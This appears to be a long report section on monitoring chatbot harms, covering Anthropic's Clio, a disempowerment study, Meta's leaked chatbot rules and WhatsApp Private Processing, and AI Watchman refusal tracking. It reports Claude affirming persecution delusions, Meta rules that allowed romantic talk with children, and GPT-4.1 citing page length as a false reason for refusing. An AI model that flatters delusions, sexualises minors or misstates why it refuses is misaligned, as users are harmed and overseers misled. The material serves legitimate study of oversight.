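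The cases that reviewers check must also resemble the traffic the company wants to measure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that a grader's error rates on a conveniently chosen set can differ from those in the main sample, which makes the correction wrong too. It recommends selecting the cases to check by the same random method as the main sample. On a feed, where a platform may weight each item by its views, errors on widely seen posts matter most.

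For monitoring, a company mostly needs to notice changes, which is easier as long as the grader's error rates stay constant. If the true rate doubled to 0.30 percent, the flagged share would rise from 1.13 to 1.27 percent, which a large sample would reveal. But an increase in false flags from 1 to 1.13 percent would produce the same rise, and a popular television series about suicide might cause one. A person would have to read some of the new flags to tell which had happened.

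### How Clio groups conversations

A grader finds only what somebody has told it to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for when Anthropic's staff don't yet know what to look for. For example, several hundred people might ask Claude to improve their CVs, all in different words and some in Spanish.

Clio first extracts attributes, called *facets*, from each conversation. Software computes simple facets, such as the number of messages, and a language model writes short descriptions of others, such as the task, leaving out private details. Clio then turns each description into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

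Next, the k-means algorithm sorts the descriptions into groups. It places a set number of centres among them, assigns each description to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The English and Spanish requests for help with a CV should end up together, even though a keyword search would separate them. A model then uses examples from each group to write a title and summary for it.

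Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a model removes any summary that could identify a person or a small organisation. Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad headings down to thousands of narrow topics. Analysts explore the groups on a map, which they can colour by attributes such as a group's growth or how often Claude refused.

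To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94 percent in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Real conversations wander more, so this is probably a best case. The researchers also audited a run on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final groups. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, covering 100 million conversations a day would cost about $18 million a year. A large platform could afford that but would hardly need to spend it, because most patterns show up in a sample.

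Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and an outside paper, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), is about extracting private information from summaries like Clio's. *CLIOPATRA* gives the example of a minimum of 50 conversations per group, which protects people less if an attacker can open enough accounts and write 49 of the conversations.

Minimum group sizes also hide rare problems. If a group must contain at least 50 conversations in a sample of 100,000, a problem that occurs in fewer than one conversation in 2,000 won't appear. A larger sample helps detect patterns that repeat, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and that a subject's absence from its results doesn't prove that nothing happened.

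### The misuse it found in 2024

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it switches off two of the protections by keeping small groups and skipping the privacy check on summaries. It can also trace the results back to accounts. Only a few authorised employees can see these results. This version helps catch abusers, but the privacy results described above don't apply to it.

In 2024, Clio revealed a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Another group of accounts used the same complicated prompt for sexually explicit role-play. A third case involved people reselling access to Claude. In several of these schemes, the wording varied enough to evade a search for identical text. These cases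 are real examples of a harm that Skumanich and Kim had described only in theory, and that tests of single replies would miss.

Anthropic also ran Clio when it thought unexpected problems were more likely. After the October 2024 release of a Claude model that could operate a computer, staff used Clio to look for risks they had missed in testing. Before that year's US elections, they used it to group conversations about politics. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaigning that Anthropic's rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material.

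Clio also helped find mistakes in Anthropic's graders. A model scored each conversation for concern from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the graders had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. Where the two measures disagreed, one was probably wrong. The graders had often flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information, and descriptions of monsters' fighting abilities in Dungeons & Dragons. They had missed many translations of sexually explicit text. The concern scores also came from a language model, so they don't prove that the graders were wrong, but knowing where false flags come from can help a company reduce them.

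On a social platform, a tool like Clio could also use information missing from Claude's conversations, such as who posted a photo. In late December 2025, such a tool would probably have shown X a fast-growing group of requests to undress women in other users' photos, even if nobody had listed that harm in advance. A platform could also see which accounts later posted text the model wrote, so an operation like the keyword spam would leave evidence both in the conversations and on the feed.

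### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic has since combined the two methods. *Who's in Charge?*, its 2026 study with outside researchers, covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It examines what the researchers call *disempowerment*, in which a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes moral judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. A conversation usually doesn't show whether this happened, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for it as none, mild, moderate or severe.

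A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as most of those about technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. The researchers then used Clio's method to group descriptions of the rated conversations, so that they could study what had happened without reading the conversations themselves.

The most common severe problem was a severe potential for false beliefs, found in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases a day. In one group of conversations, Claude responded to elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated everyday events as proof. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

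The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018 percent, users had done something they seemed to regret, such as sending a romantic message that Claude had written. One group's summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me". The researchers consider these figures a probable minimum, because few people return to a chatbot to report the consequences. However, conversations flagged by mistake inflate the figures.

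The margins of error are narrow (0.045 to 0.052 percent for false beliefs), but they cover only chance variation in the sample. The first model missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. Over 95 percent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but on a four-level scale, a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every conversation except the severe ones. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, two thirds of the 0.076 percent would be mistakes. The researchers warn against treating the results as precise.

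The groups exposed one of the grader's errors. The grader was supposed to find users who treat Claude as a superior, but some of the groups contained users who made Claude call *them* "Master". A count alone would have combined the two. Any company that publishes a prevalence figure could check it by grouping what its grader flagged and examining the groups.

Rates also varied by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of Claude's use. An assistant in a messaging app probably gets fewer questions about programming and more about relationships, so its overall rate could be several times higher than Claude's even if it would answer any given question the same way.

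To track changes over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer. Moderate and severe problems became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the rise took months, and the researchers don't attribute it to the models. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as better models made fewer obvious mistakes, people with ordinary complaints may have stopped leaving ratings, which would make troubled conversations a larger share of those rated. Conversations on the same subjects also became riskier over the year, so a change in subjects doesn't fully explain the trend. The rise would have given a monitoring team good reason to investigate, but not yet to withdraw a model.

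### What outsiders can check

Anthropic published the prompts and rating scales from its disempowerment study. Another company could use them on its own chatbot's conversations, and researchers could try them on public collections such as WildChat, but only Anthropic can repeat the study on Claude's traffic. In both of its studies, Anthropic also used its own models to grade conversations with Claude. OpenAI published less, and outsiders cannot repeat its method even on other data.

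Outsiders can test a model's replies more easily than they can check OpenAI's counts of users in distress. In September 2026, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, an open set of tests that it developed with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts. The tests can show how a model answers a person in distress, but not how many such people there are. Outsiders can also examine what happens after a warning sign. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of this failure, which even a perfect count of teenagers at risk would not have fixed.

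Courts and governments can demand more. Several US states have sent OpenAI a subpoena about users' safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). But what they obtain may not become public. In a lawsuit over a teenager's death, OpenAI submitted the full chat transcripts under seal. Their contents gave it good reason to do so, but the public cannot judge the case from the extracts each side chose to quote.

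An independent auditor could settle much of the uncertainty about OpenAI's figures without publishing anyone's messages. A few clinicians working in a secure room could review 1,000 randomly chosen flagged users and report how many were real cases. Privacy is the obvious objection, since strangers would be reading people's most private conversations. However, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people already read some ChatGPT prompts, including sensitive ones, to improve OpenAI's models. A small audit with the users' consent, or with names removed and strict limits on access, would add only modestly to that existing review and would have a stronger justification.

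### Prevalence and cause

OpenAI's figures measure its users' mental state, so even a perfect audit of them would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone suicidal. Some people in any group of a billion are in crisis, and people may turn to a chatbot because they are already unhappy, especially at night or when they have nobody else to talk to.

Differences in who uses a chatbot can make a helpful product look harmful. For example, a million heavy users might include 4,000 who would be in crisis without the chatbot, while a million non-users include 1,000 in crisis. If the chatbot helps a quarter of those 4,000 out of crisis, 3,000 remain. Heavy users still have three times the crisis rate of non-users, even though the chatbot has only helped. A harmful chatbot could likewise look harmless if it mostly attracted people who were already doing well.

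The details of a conversation don't show whether the chatbot caused harm either. In *Who's in Charge?*, users with distorted beliefs typically asked Claude to confirm them, Claude did so, and the beliefs grew more elaborate as the conversation continued. Claude's confirmation may have fed the beliefs, or they might have grown anyway. In the lawsuit over the teenager's death, OpenAI pointed to facts about his mental health and life circumstances. Transcripts of his conversations with ChatGPT can't show what he would have done without it.

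Randomised trials are better suited to questions of cause. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) presents work with the MIT Media Lab that included one. A trial can only show the effect of what researchers randomise. If they assign people different versions of a chatbot but let them choose how long to use it, any difference between heavy and light users is only an association. A company could also use its small user trials to test whether an update affects distress, if it chose the users at random and compared their later signs of distress with those of other users. It would be hard to defend withholding an update from all other users for weeks if it made replies to suicidal people safer, so the method suits changes whose effect on safety is uncertain.

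Companies don't have to prove that bad replies cause harm before fixing them. If ChatGPT confirms a user's belief that the neighbours are spying through the walls, the reply is wrong whether or not it made the illness worse, and a grader can count such replies. This is another reason to publish the rate of bad replies as well as the number of people in distress.

Waiting for firmer proof can also do harm. OpenAI's research with MIT had troubling findings about heavy users, and safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. Those colleagues may have been right, but a reminder to take a break does little damage even if heavy use turns out to be harmless. OpenAI added one only months later, after reports of how badly some users had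 been affected.

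## Meta AI in private messages: chatbot rules, teenagers and the limits of observation

OpenAI and Anthropic can search conversations for harm because they can process what their users write. Meta can do the same in some of its apps but has deliberately given up part of that ability on WhatsApp. Meta's chatbots include the assistant Meta AI and *AI characters* with invented personalities, which chat with users one to one. Many of those users are young. According to a survey cited by US senator Edward Markey, 72 percent of teenagers have used AI companion chatbots, from any company, at least once.

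### What Meta's rules permitted

On 14 August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) carries the Reuters report in full. The rules allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, and to praise the body of a shirtless eight-year-old in loving terms. They did not allow it to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, they also did not allow it to describe sexual actions to a child during role-play.

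Other passages allowed Meta AI to write false stories about real people if it added a disclaimer. They also allowed it to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, despite a general ban on hate speech.

Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, which Meta confirmed was genuine. After Reuters sent questions in early August, the company removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and admitted that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters asked about, and it declined to share the new version.

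The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. Its readers could reasonably have assumed the chatbots were breaking Meta's rules.

### A perfect score against a bad rule

Measuring compliance would not have exposed the problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Meta grades 100,000 conversations with teenagers under the old rules. The chatbot is romantic in 300 of them, which the rules allow, and in 20 of those it also describes sexual acts, which the rules prohibit. A grader that makes no mistakes reports 20 violations. After an update, violations fall to five, but romantic conversations rise to 400. The dashboard shows a 75 percent improvement even though the number of harmful conversations has grown by a third.

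A larger sample or a better grader would give the same misleading result, because the test would still measure how well the replies match the document. Training the model on the same document makes this worse, since raters may accept a romantic reply to a child and so train the model to produce such replies.

When the company corrects the rule, the count rises from five to 400 overnight, even though the chatbot has not changed. To find out how long the problem has existed, staff have to regrade old conversations under the new rule, which they can do only if the company has kept some.

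Evidence that a rule is wrong has to come from people or methods that don't rely on that rule. Parents can complain, analysts can group conversations without a list of violations, and outside testers can apply their own standards. The easiest method is to publish the rules. Almost any parent could have objected to the passage about the eight-year-old without seeing any conversations. Meta's own reviewers read and approved the document, so another internal review might not have helped much.

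### New safeguards, and what parents see

Two weeks after the Reuters report, Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that rates media for families, recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI. Its full assessment covered Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the Meta AI app. Testers used accounts modelled on teenagers and found that crisis resources sometimes failed to appear even when they explicitly described self-harm.

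Meta announced new safeguards in October. Mosseri and Wang (2025) wrote in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that Meta's AIs should avoid answers that would feel out of place in a film for ages 13 and over. Teenagers could talk only to a limited group of AI characters, on subjects such as education and sport, and parents would be able to block these characters. But Fortune (2025) reported that parents could not turn off the assistant or read full chats.

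In January 2026, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. This probably protected teenagers more than the parental controls did, because parents did not have to set anything up. But the pause only covers users Meta identifies as teenagers. The company uses software to find teenagers who claim to be adults, and any it misses keep their access.

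Parents who supervise a teenager's account got an "Insights" tab in April, as The American Bazaar (2026) reported. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* explains that the tab shows up to ten topics from the past seven days, but not the teenager's messages or Meta AI's replies. The topics are broad, so questions about a sprained ankle, depression and drug use would all appear as "Health and Well-being". Parents who look for more detail see every possible subtopic, whether or not the teenager asked about it. Very short messages may not appear under any topic.

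Meta presents the list as a way to start a conversation, and it suits that purpose. Teenagers can see the same list and keep some privacy. But the 2025 scandal was about what Meta's chatbots said, which the list leaves out. A parent whose child was having a romantic exchange with a chatbot might have seen only "Relationships", or "Writing", which includes romantic writing.

### Whether the safeguards work

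In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) published another assessment with a Stanford Medicine laboratory. It found that leading chatbots, including Meta AI, had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but consistently failed to recognise other mental-health conditions. Meta replied that the test came before important updates (Education Week, 2025). This may well be true, but a company that often updates its chatbot can say the same about almost any one-off test. A repeat test would help show whether the updates made a difference, but Common Sense Media does not appear to have published one for Meta AI in 2026.

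Courts in New Mexico have ruled on Meta's treatment of children more broadly. In March 2026, a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for violating a consumer protection law. In August, a judge found that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million and adopt safety measures over five years, including safeguards for AI chatbots, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (2026). The order covers only children in New Mexico and gives no deadline for the measures, and Meta plans to appeal (PBS News, 2026). The state sued in December 2023 (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026), almost two years before Meta announced its new safeguards for teenagers, so the case is poor evidence of whether those safeguards work.

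Later that month, Meta settled with 52 other attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes changes to feeds, notifications, time limits and age checks, but none to chatbots. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) that the deal was weaker than what his state had won.

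An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data to evaluate how the company carries out the settlement. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it. But the public will probably not see the auditor's reports, and Meta could meet every term without making teenagers much safer. Arturo Béjar, a former child safety leader at Meta, therefore wants independent measurement of the harm that young people experience, which would also be the best way to discover a bad rule.

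These checks mostly don't cover WhatsApp, which Zuckerberg has called the leading place where people use Meta AI. Parents' insights cover Facebook, Messenger and Instagram, and the changes ordered in New Mexico don't apply to WhatsApp because the judge found that it did not contribute to the nuisance, according to Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million*.

### Sealed hardware on WhatsApp

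WhatsApp encrypts personal messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. Large language models usually run on a company's servers, which have to decrypt a message before the model can summarise it. Meta (2025) announced Private Processing, a system designed to let a model process messages on a server without giving the company access to the text. Its first uses were summarising unread messages and helping users write.

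The system relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a server whose hardware keeps out the rest of the machine and the people who run it. Someone who returns from a flight to 80 messages in a family chat, for example, could ask for a summary. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), which the company updated in October 2026, explains the process.

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a real WhatsApp app but not whose it is.
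2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay that another company runs. The relay hides the phone's internet address while Meta's system chooses a server.
3. The server sends a signed report from its hardware, with a *digest* of the software it is running. A digest is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The phone checks it against a log kept by a third company and sends nothing if they don't match.
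4. The phone encrypts the 80 messages with a key that only the phone and the sealed hardware hold. The model writes the summary, the hardware encrypts it and sends it back, and the system keeps no access to the messages after the session.

This removes most of the signals used to monitor ChatGPT and Claude. Meta cannot read a sample of replies, group conversations by subject or replay them with its next model. It also cannot link repeated abuse to one account, because the requests are anonymous. Some models inside the system may classify what users write, but Meta has designed the system so that staff cannot see the results or infer them from the amount of data passing between the models.

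If a classifier recognises a suicidal message, the assistant can still show the user a helpline number without Meta learning that it did. The company therefore keeps much of its ability to prevent harm but loses most of its ability to find out how often prevention fails.

The privacy protection also has limits. Meta acknowledges that researchers have broken into trusted execution environments under certain conditions, and that some data may travel unencrypted between graphics chips in the same server. When a question needs current information, the model sends a search query of up to 100 characters out of the sealed system in readable form. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the query, but its wording might reveal who they are. Beebom's *WhatsApp Private Processing* objects that the system adds a third point of access to a conversation between two people. The feature is optional,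 and WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting lets people stop their messages from being used for AI features.

### What Meta and others can still measure

A small grader on the phone could read each reply after the phone decrypts it, then warn the user or offer to send a report. A phone can't run the largest models, so the grader would make more mistakes than a larger one. The conversations would also stay private only as long as the user decided what left the phone. If the grader alerted Meta automatically, the user's own phone would be putting them under surveillance again.

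Users can report bad replies, but a teenager who enjoys a romantic chat with a bot has no reason to do so. WhatsApp also lets users export a record of their requests, the answers and the software that produced them, which could help an outside investigator. The feature is off by default, so few people are likely to have such a record when something goes wrong.

Meta could also count harmful replies without seeing any of them, using a method called *differential privacy*. Suppose the sealed hardware handles a million conversations a day, no more than one per person, and a grader inside it flags 1,000. Before releasing the total, the software adds or subtracts a random number, on average about 20. Meta might see 1,017, which is accurate enough to notice if flags rise by a quarter. If the random numbers follow a Laplace distribution with a scale of 20, one person's conversation changes the probability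 of any published total by a factor of at most *e* to the power of 1/20, or about 5 percent. Even someone who knew whether the grader had flagged each of the other 999,999 conversations would learn very little about the last one. If 100 machines each added their own noise, the typical error would be about ten times larger, so Meta would have to count over a longer period.

Meta already exports numerical counters from the sealed system, mainly to keep it running reliably. Meta has promised that nobody can observe a classifier's results, which seems to rule out exporting a count of flagged replies, but the company could make an exception for totals with random noise added. Reviewers could not read the flagged conversations, so they would still have to measure the classifier's errors on other conversations, perhaps from volunteers. The count might not separate teenagers from adults, because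 the main fields that Meta lists for exported records include language, time zone and country, but not age.

Testers with dummy accounts can see every reply they get, even on an encrypted system. Torney (2025) told the US Senate that Common Sense Media had tested leading chatbots this way for risks ranging from eating disorders to dangerous advice. These tests would be much more useful if they were repeated. With 200 scripted conversations a month, a tester could usually tell a failure rate of 20 percent from one of 10 percent, and Meta would find it harder to dismiss the results as out of date. Private Processing also helps, because anonymous requests make it harder for a company to recognise testers and give them better answers.

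The system can also publicly log digests of the model and system prompt. Testers could then see that a prompt had changed, though not its new text, and run their tests again. After May 2025, outsiders could see edits to Grok's published system prompt, but not the code that added old instructions in July. Logging digests of that code would at least have shown that the code had changed.

Dummy accounts cannot show how many real teenagers have a given conversation, and companies may prohibit them. eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* reports that OpenAI bars unsolicited safety testing, but that a Meta contractor tested rival chatbots anyway. Meta therefore has people who know how to do this kind of testing.

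### The case against watching

People who object to monitoring private chats regard it as surveillance even when its purpose is safety. To find one dangerous conversation in a thousand, a company has to process the other 999. Users also have to trust whoever controls the records later, which may be someone they did not expect. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general intervened in the bankruptcy of the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the company holds private conversations about users' mental health and relationships, and the states want protections in any sale.

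Surveillance can also stop people from speaking. A gay teenager with hostile parents, or a woman whose violent husband checks her phone, may not ask for help if someone else might read the question. The number of alarming conversations might fall after a company announced that it was monitoring them, and its safety team could easily mistake this for success, because monitoring cannot count the questions that people decided not to ask.

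Reports to the police carry the greatest risk for the person flagged. In the earlier example of a grader that looks for suicidal users, 88 of every 100 people flagged were not at risk. An unexpected police visit may also make matters worse for someone in crisis. Once a company has built a system that reports suicidal messages, a government could demand that it also report messages about protests or illegal abortions.

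### Which replies work for which harms

Supporters of monitoring answer that companies can publish only totals, delete conversations quickly, ask for consent and let independent experts check the system. Each of these measures addresses only some of the harms.

| Harm | How to find it | Can other people's chats stay private? |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that permits harmful replies | Outsiders read the rule | Yes |
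| Bad replies to many users | Dummy accounts and noisy totals | Yes |
| One person in immediate danger | A grader on the phone or in sealed hardware | Yes, if it only offers help to the user |
| A delusion or dependence that grows over weeks | Conversations from volunteers | Yes, but volunteers may be unusual |
| Use of a chatbot to harm other people | Links between accounts, and victims' reports | Often no |

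Reporting only totals addresses the privacy objection well when the fault is in the chatbot. If Meta AI gives thousands of teenagers bad advice about eating, engineers need to know how often it happens and on which subjects, but not who the teenagers are. Minimum group sizes, such as those used in Clio, or random noise added to the totals can protect individuals. Because totals don't identify anyone, they can't be used to get help to a particular suicidal teenager. The assistant can offer a helpline number or ask whether the teenager wants it to contact a trusted adult, but alerting somebody without permission means giving up the teenager's privacy.

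Short retention would have reduced the problem at Character.AI, since nobody can sell conversations that the company has deleted. It also works well for monitoring faults that show up within one conversation. But a delusion may take weeks to develop, and a company that deletes everything after a day cannot follow its development. Volunteers could agree to longer storage, as the participants in WildChat agreed to share their chats. People with delusions of persecution would probably be among the last to volunteer, so a study would have to treat its results as a minimum estimate of how common such delusions are. If the volunteers shared group chats, their friends would need to consent too.

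Independent experts can check a company's privacy promises. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review the design and implementation of Private Processing, and the firm's *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists two reviews of Meta's fixes before the final report. Such a review can give users more reason to believe that Meta can't read their messages, but it doesn't test whether the assistant gives good answers. Oversight also can't make excessive data collection acceptable. After the August settlement, the privacy group EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) called for more action on Meta's "abusive underlying data practices", and an auditor could document those practices without stopping them.

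These replies are weakest when people use a chatbot against others. Abusers won't consent to monitoring, aggregate counts don't identify them, and quick deletion removes the evidence linking their accounts. That loss seems acceptable for WhatsApp's writing help, because a scammer can easily find another writing tool and recipients can report the messages. It would be much harder to accept for a photo editor like Grok's. If Meta ran one in a sealed system, it could not see that hundreds of users were undressing the same classmate in photos, and she might find out only if one of them shared a picture.

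## Monitoring from outside the company: AI Watchman and Google's Reddit study

Outsiders cannot sample Meta AI's private conversations, but they can question a chatbot themselves and read people's public complaints. Researchers have used both methods to build measuring systems that don't need a company's logs. AI Watchman repeatedly gives models the same prompts and records which ones they refuse. A team at Google collected 18 months of complaints from Reddit's discussion forums. AI Watchman tests models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the Reddit posts concern AI products of every kind, so neither project concentrates on social networks' own chatbots.

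### 3,121 pages to repeat

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) uses AI Watchman to study which social issues a model declines to write about and whether this changes. This required text on many subjects, worded so that a model had no other reason to refuse. The researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, which polls Americans on public issues, and added 20 that other researchers had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. They searched Wikipedia for each of the 421 topics and kept up to ten relevant pages. Some pages served several topics, so the collection came to 3,121 pages in 52 categories. The researchers always use the same version of each page so that later edits to Wikipedia can't affect the results.

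Each prompt consists of the words "repeat after me:" and the text of one page. If a model repeats the page on skilled workers but refuses the one on the history of abortion, the subject is the most likely reason, because the instruction and the encyclopaedic tone are the same in both prompts. The refusal rate helps to locate a model's limits, but it doesn't measure the share of users who run into them, because hardly anyone uses a chatbot this way.

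A program detects refusals by looking for error codes and stock phrases such as "I can't repeat". The researchers compiled the phrases by reading each model's answers from the first round. GPT-4.1 often replied that a page was too long, so from mid-August 2025 the system tried again with the first 19,000 characters. GPT-4.1 still cited length in about 70 percent of its refusals. A model's stated reason for refusing is weak evidence of the real one. For example, GPT-4.1 cited length when it refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, although it had repeated longer pages more than 380 times.

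The program also misses evasions. When asked to repeat a page about Taiwan, DeepSeek once replied that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". In other cases, a model promised the whole text but stopped halfway. Dai and colleagues studied such answers separately and left them out of the refusal rate. In September 2025 that rate was 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 percent for GPT-5. The fall is probably real, since OpenAI had said that GPT-5 would refuse less. But the company was also moving from flat refusals towards partial answers and summaries, so some of the fall may be a change in how the model declines. The researchers had to write an almost entirely new list of phrases for GPT-5, and anyone who runs such a system for years will have to do this repeatedly.

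### Israel and abortion

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's image in the world rose from 20 to 60 percent. GPT-5 and OpenAI's separate moderation filter showed no such rise. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5 began refusing two of the ten pages on abortion, having refused none before, and GPT-4.1 refused three shortly afterwards. At the time, the Texas legislature was passing a bill that allows private individuals to sue people who distribute abortion medication.

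These percentages are based on very few pages. The rise for Israel was probably about four pages, since no topic had many more than ten. Models also choose their words partly at random, so they can refuse a prompt one day and answer it the next. Over the summer, there were 173 pages that GPT-4.1 sometimes repeated and sometimes refused to repeat. AI Watchman gives each prompt only once per round, so a chance refusal looks the same as a new policy. With 52 categories, four sets of model answers and a round every two weeks, the system produces about 5,400 readings a year, so a one-in-1,000 fluke should occur about five times.

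To check the rise in refusals on abortion, Dai and colleagues ran four of the prompts another 100 times each.

| Wikipedia page | In the regular rounds | Refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88, and 12 evasions |
| Anti-abortion movements | Never refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | Never refused | 0 |

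The page on anti-abortion movements is the most informative. GPT-4.1 had never refused it in a regular round but now did so three times out of four. If that had been its rate all summer, three rounds in a row without a refusal would have happened only about once in 64 times. GPT-4.1 therefore probably did become more restrictive. The researchers describe no such check for Israel, and Metaxa and Engler later wrote only that refusals there "may have" risen. (Metaxa is one of AI Watchman's creators.)

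### Fifteen to 25 repeats

Metaxa and Engler conclude from their early work that a tester should repeat each prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. If a model refuses a prompt with probability *p*, the share of refusals in *n* repeats has a margin of error of about 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a prompt the model refuses half the time, 20 repeats give a margin of 22 percentage points. The tester can then distinguish that prompt from one the model always refuses, but not from one it refuses 60 percent of the time. Halving the margin requires four times as many repeats.

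An average over many prompts requires fewer repeats of each prompt, because chance differences between pages mostly cancel out. One answer to each of the 3,121 pages is enough to estimate GPT-5's overall refusal rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. AI Watchman's regular rounds can therefore show quite reliably that GPT-5 refuses less than GPT-4.1, but they can't show that GPT-5 has changed its behaviour on abortion.

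One round of tests cost about $10 for DeepSeek in both languages, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly rounds for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300. Repeating every test 15 to 25 times would raise that to roughly $170,000 to $360,000, most of it spent on pages where nothing changes. A cheaper plan is to run every page once and repeat only the suspicious ones. At 5 to 7 cents per prompt, 100 repeats of ten pages with GPT-5 would cost $50 to $70. The tester should also repeat related pages that look normal, since the regular rounds missed the change on anti-abortion movements.

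### Dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalised

Metaxa and Engler give four reasons why the public learns too little about a language model from a single audit. Models are *dynamic*, since their answers vary at random and change with unannounced updates and the web pages they search. They are *ephemeral*, as when Google's AI summaries vanish after the user closes the page. They are *embedded* in larger products, and a phone may run a smaller model than the website does. And they are *personalised* through their memory of each user.

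AI Watchman handles the first two problems well because it queries models regularly and keeps a dated public record of their answers. It does little about the other two, because it tests models without the surrounding product or a user's history. Nobody yet knows how much that history matters for political answers. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying this, but said it was too early for definite conclusions about bias or accuracy.

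On X, Grok can give the same user different answers to the same question in different threads, because it reads the thread before it replies. An outside tester would have to vary the thread as well as the question and the user. With 20 repeats, ten sample threads and five invented users, testing one question would take 1,000 prompts.

### Why a change doesn't reveal its cause

When refusals rise, the company may have trained the model further, changed a filter or given a new version the old model's name. The tester's own program may also have caused the rise. AI Watchman rules out some explanations because it always uses the same Wikipedia text, repeats its tests to check for chance variation, and changed how it handles long pages before taking either Israel reading. Most of the remaining explanations involve events inside the company.

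The timing does little to show which explanation is right, because some of the 421 social issues will be in the news in any week, and Israel had been in the news for almost two years. OpenAI may have reacted to the war or to the Texas bill, but it announced nothing. If the company had wanted its products to be more cautious about Israel, it would be odd to change GPT-4.1 but not the newer GPT-5. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may try out policies on individual models. That is possible, but an unintended effect of an update to GPT-4.1 would look the same.

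GPT-5's abortion refusals returned to their old level a week later, according to Metaxa and Engler. This is consistent with either a temporary rule for the duration of the debate or a faulty update that somebody noticed and reversed. The kind of change log that Abraham and Bucknall want companies to disclose could show which explanation is right. Without one, a journalist can still use the record to ask OpenAI specifically what changed in the first days of September.

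### The developer interface and the product

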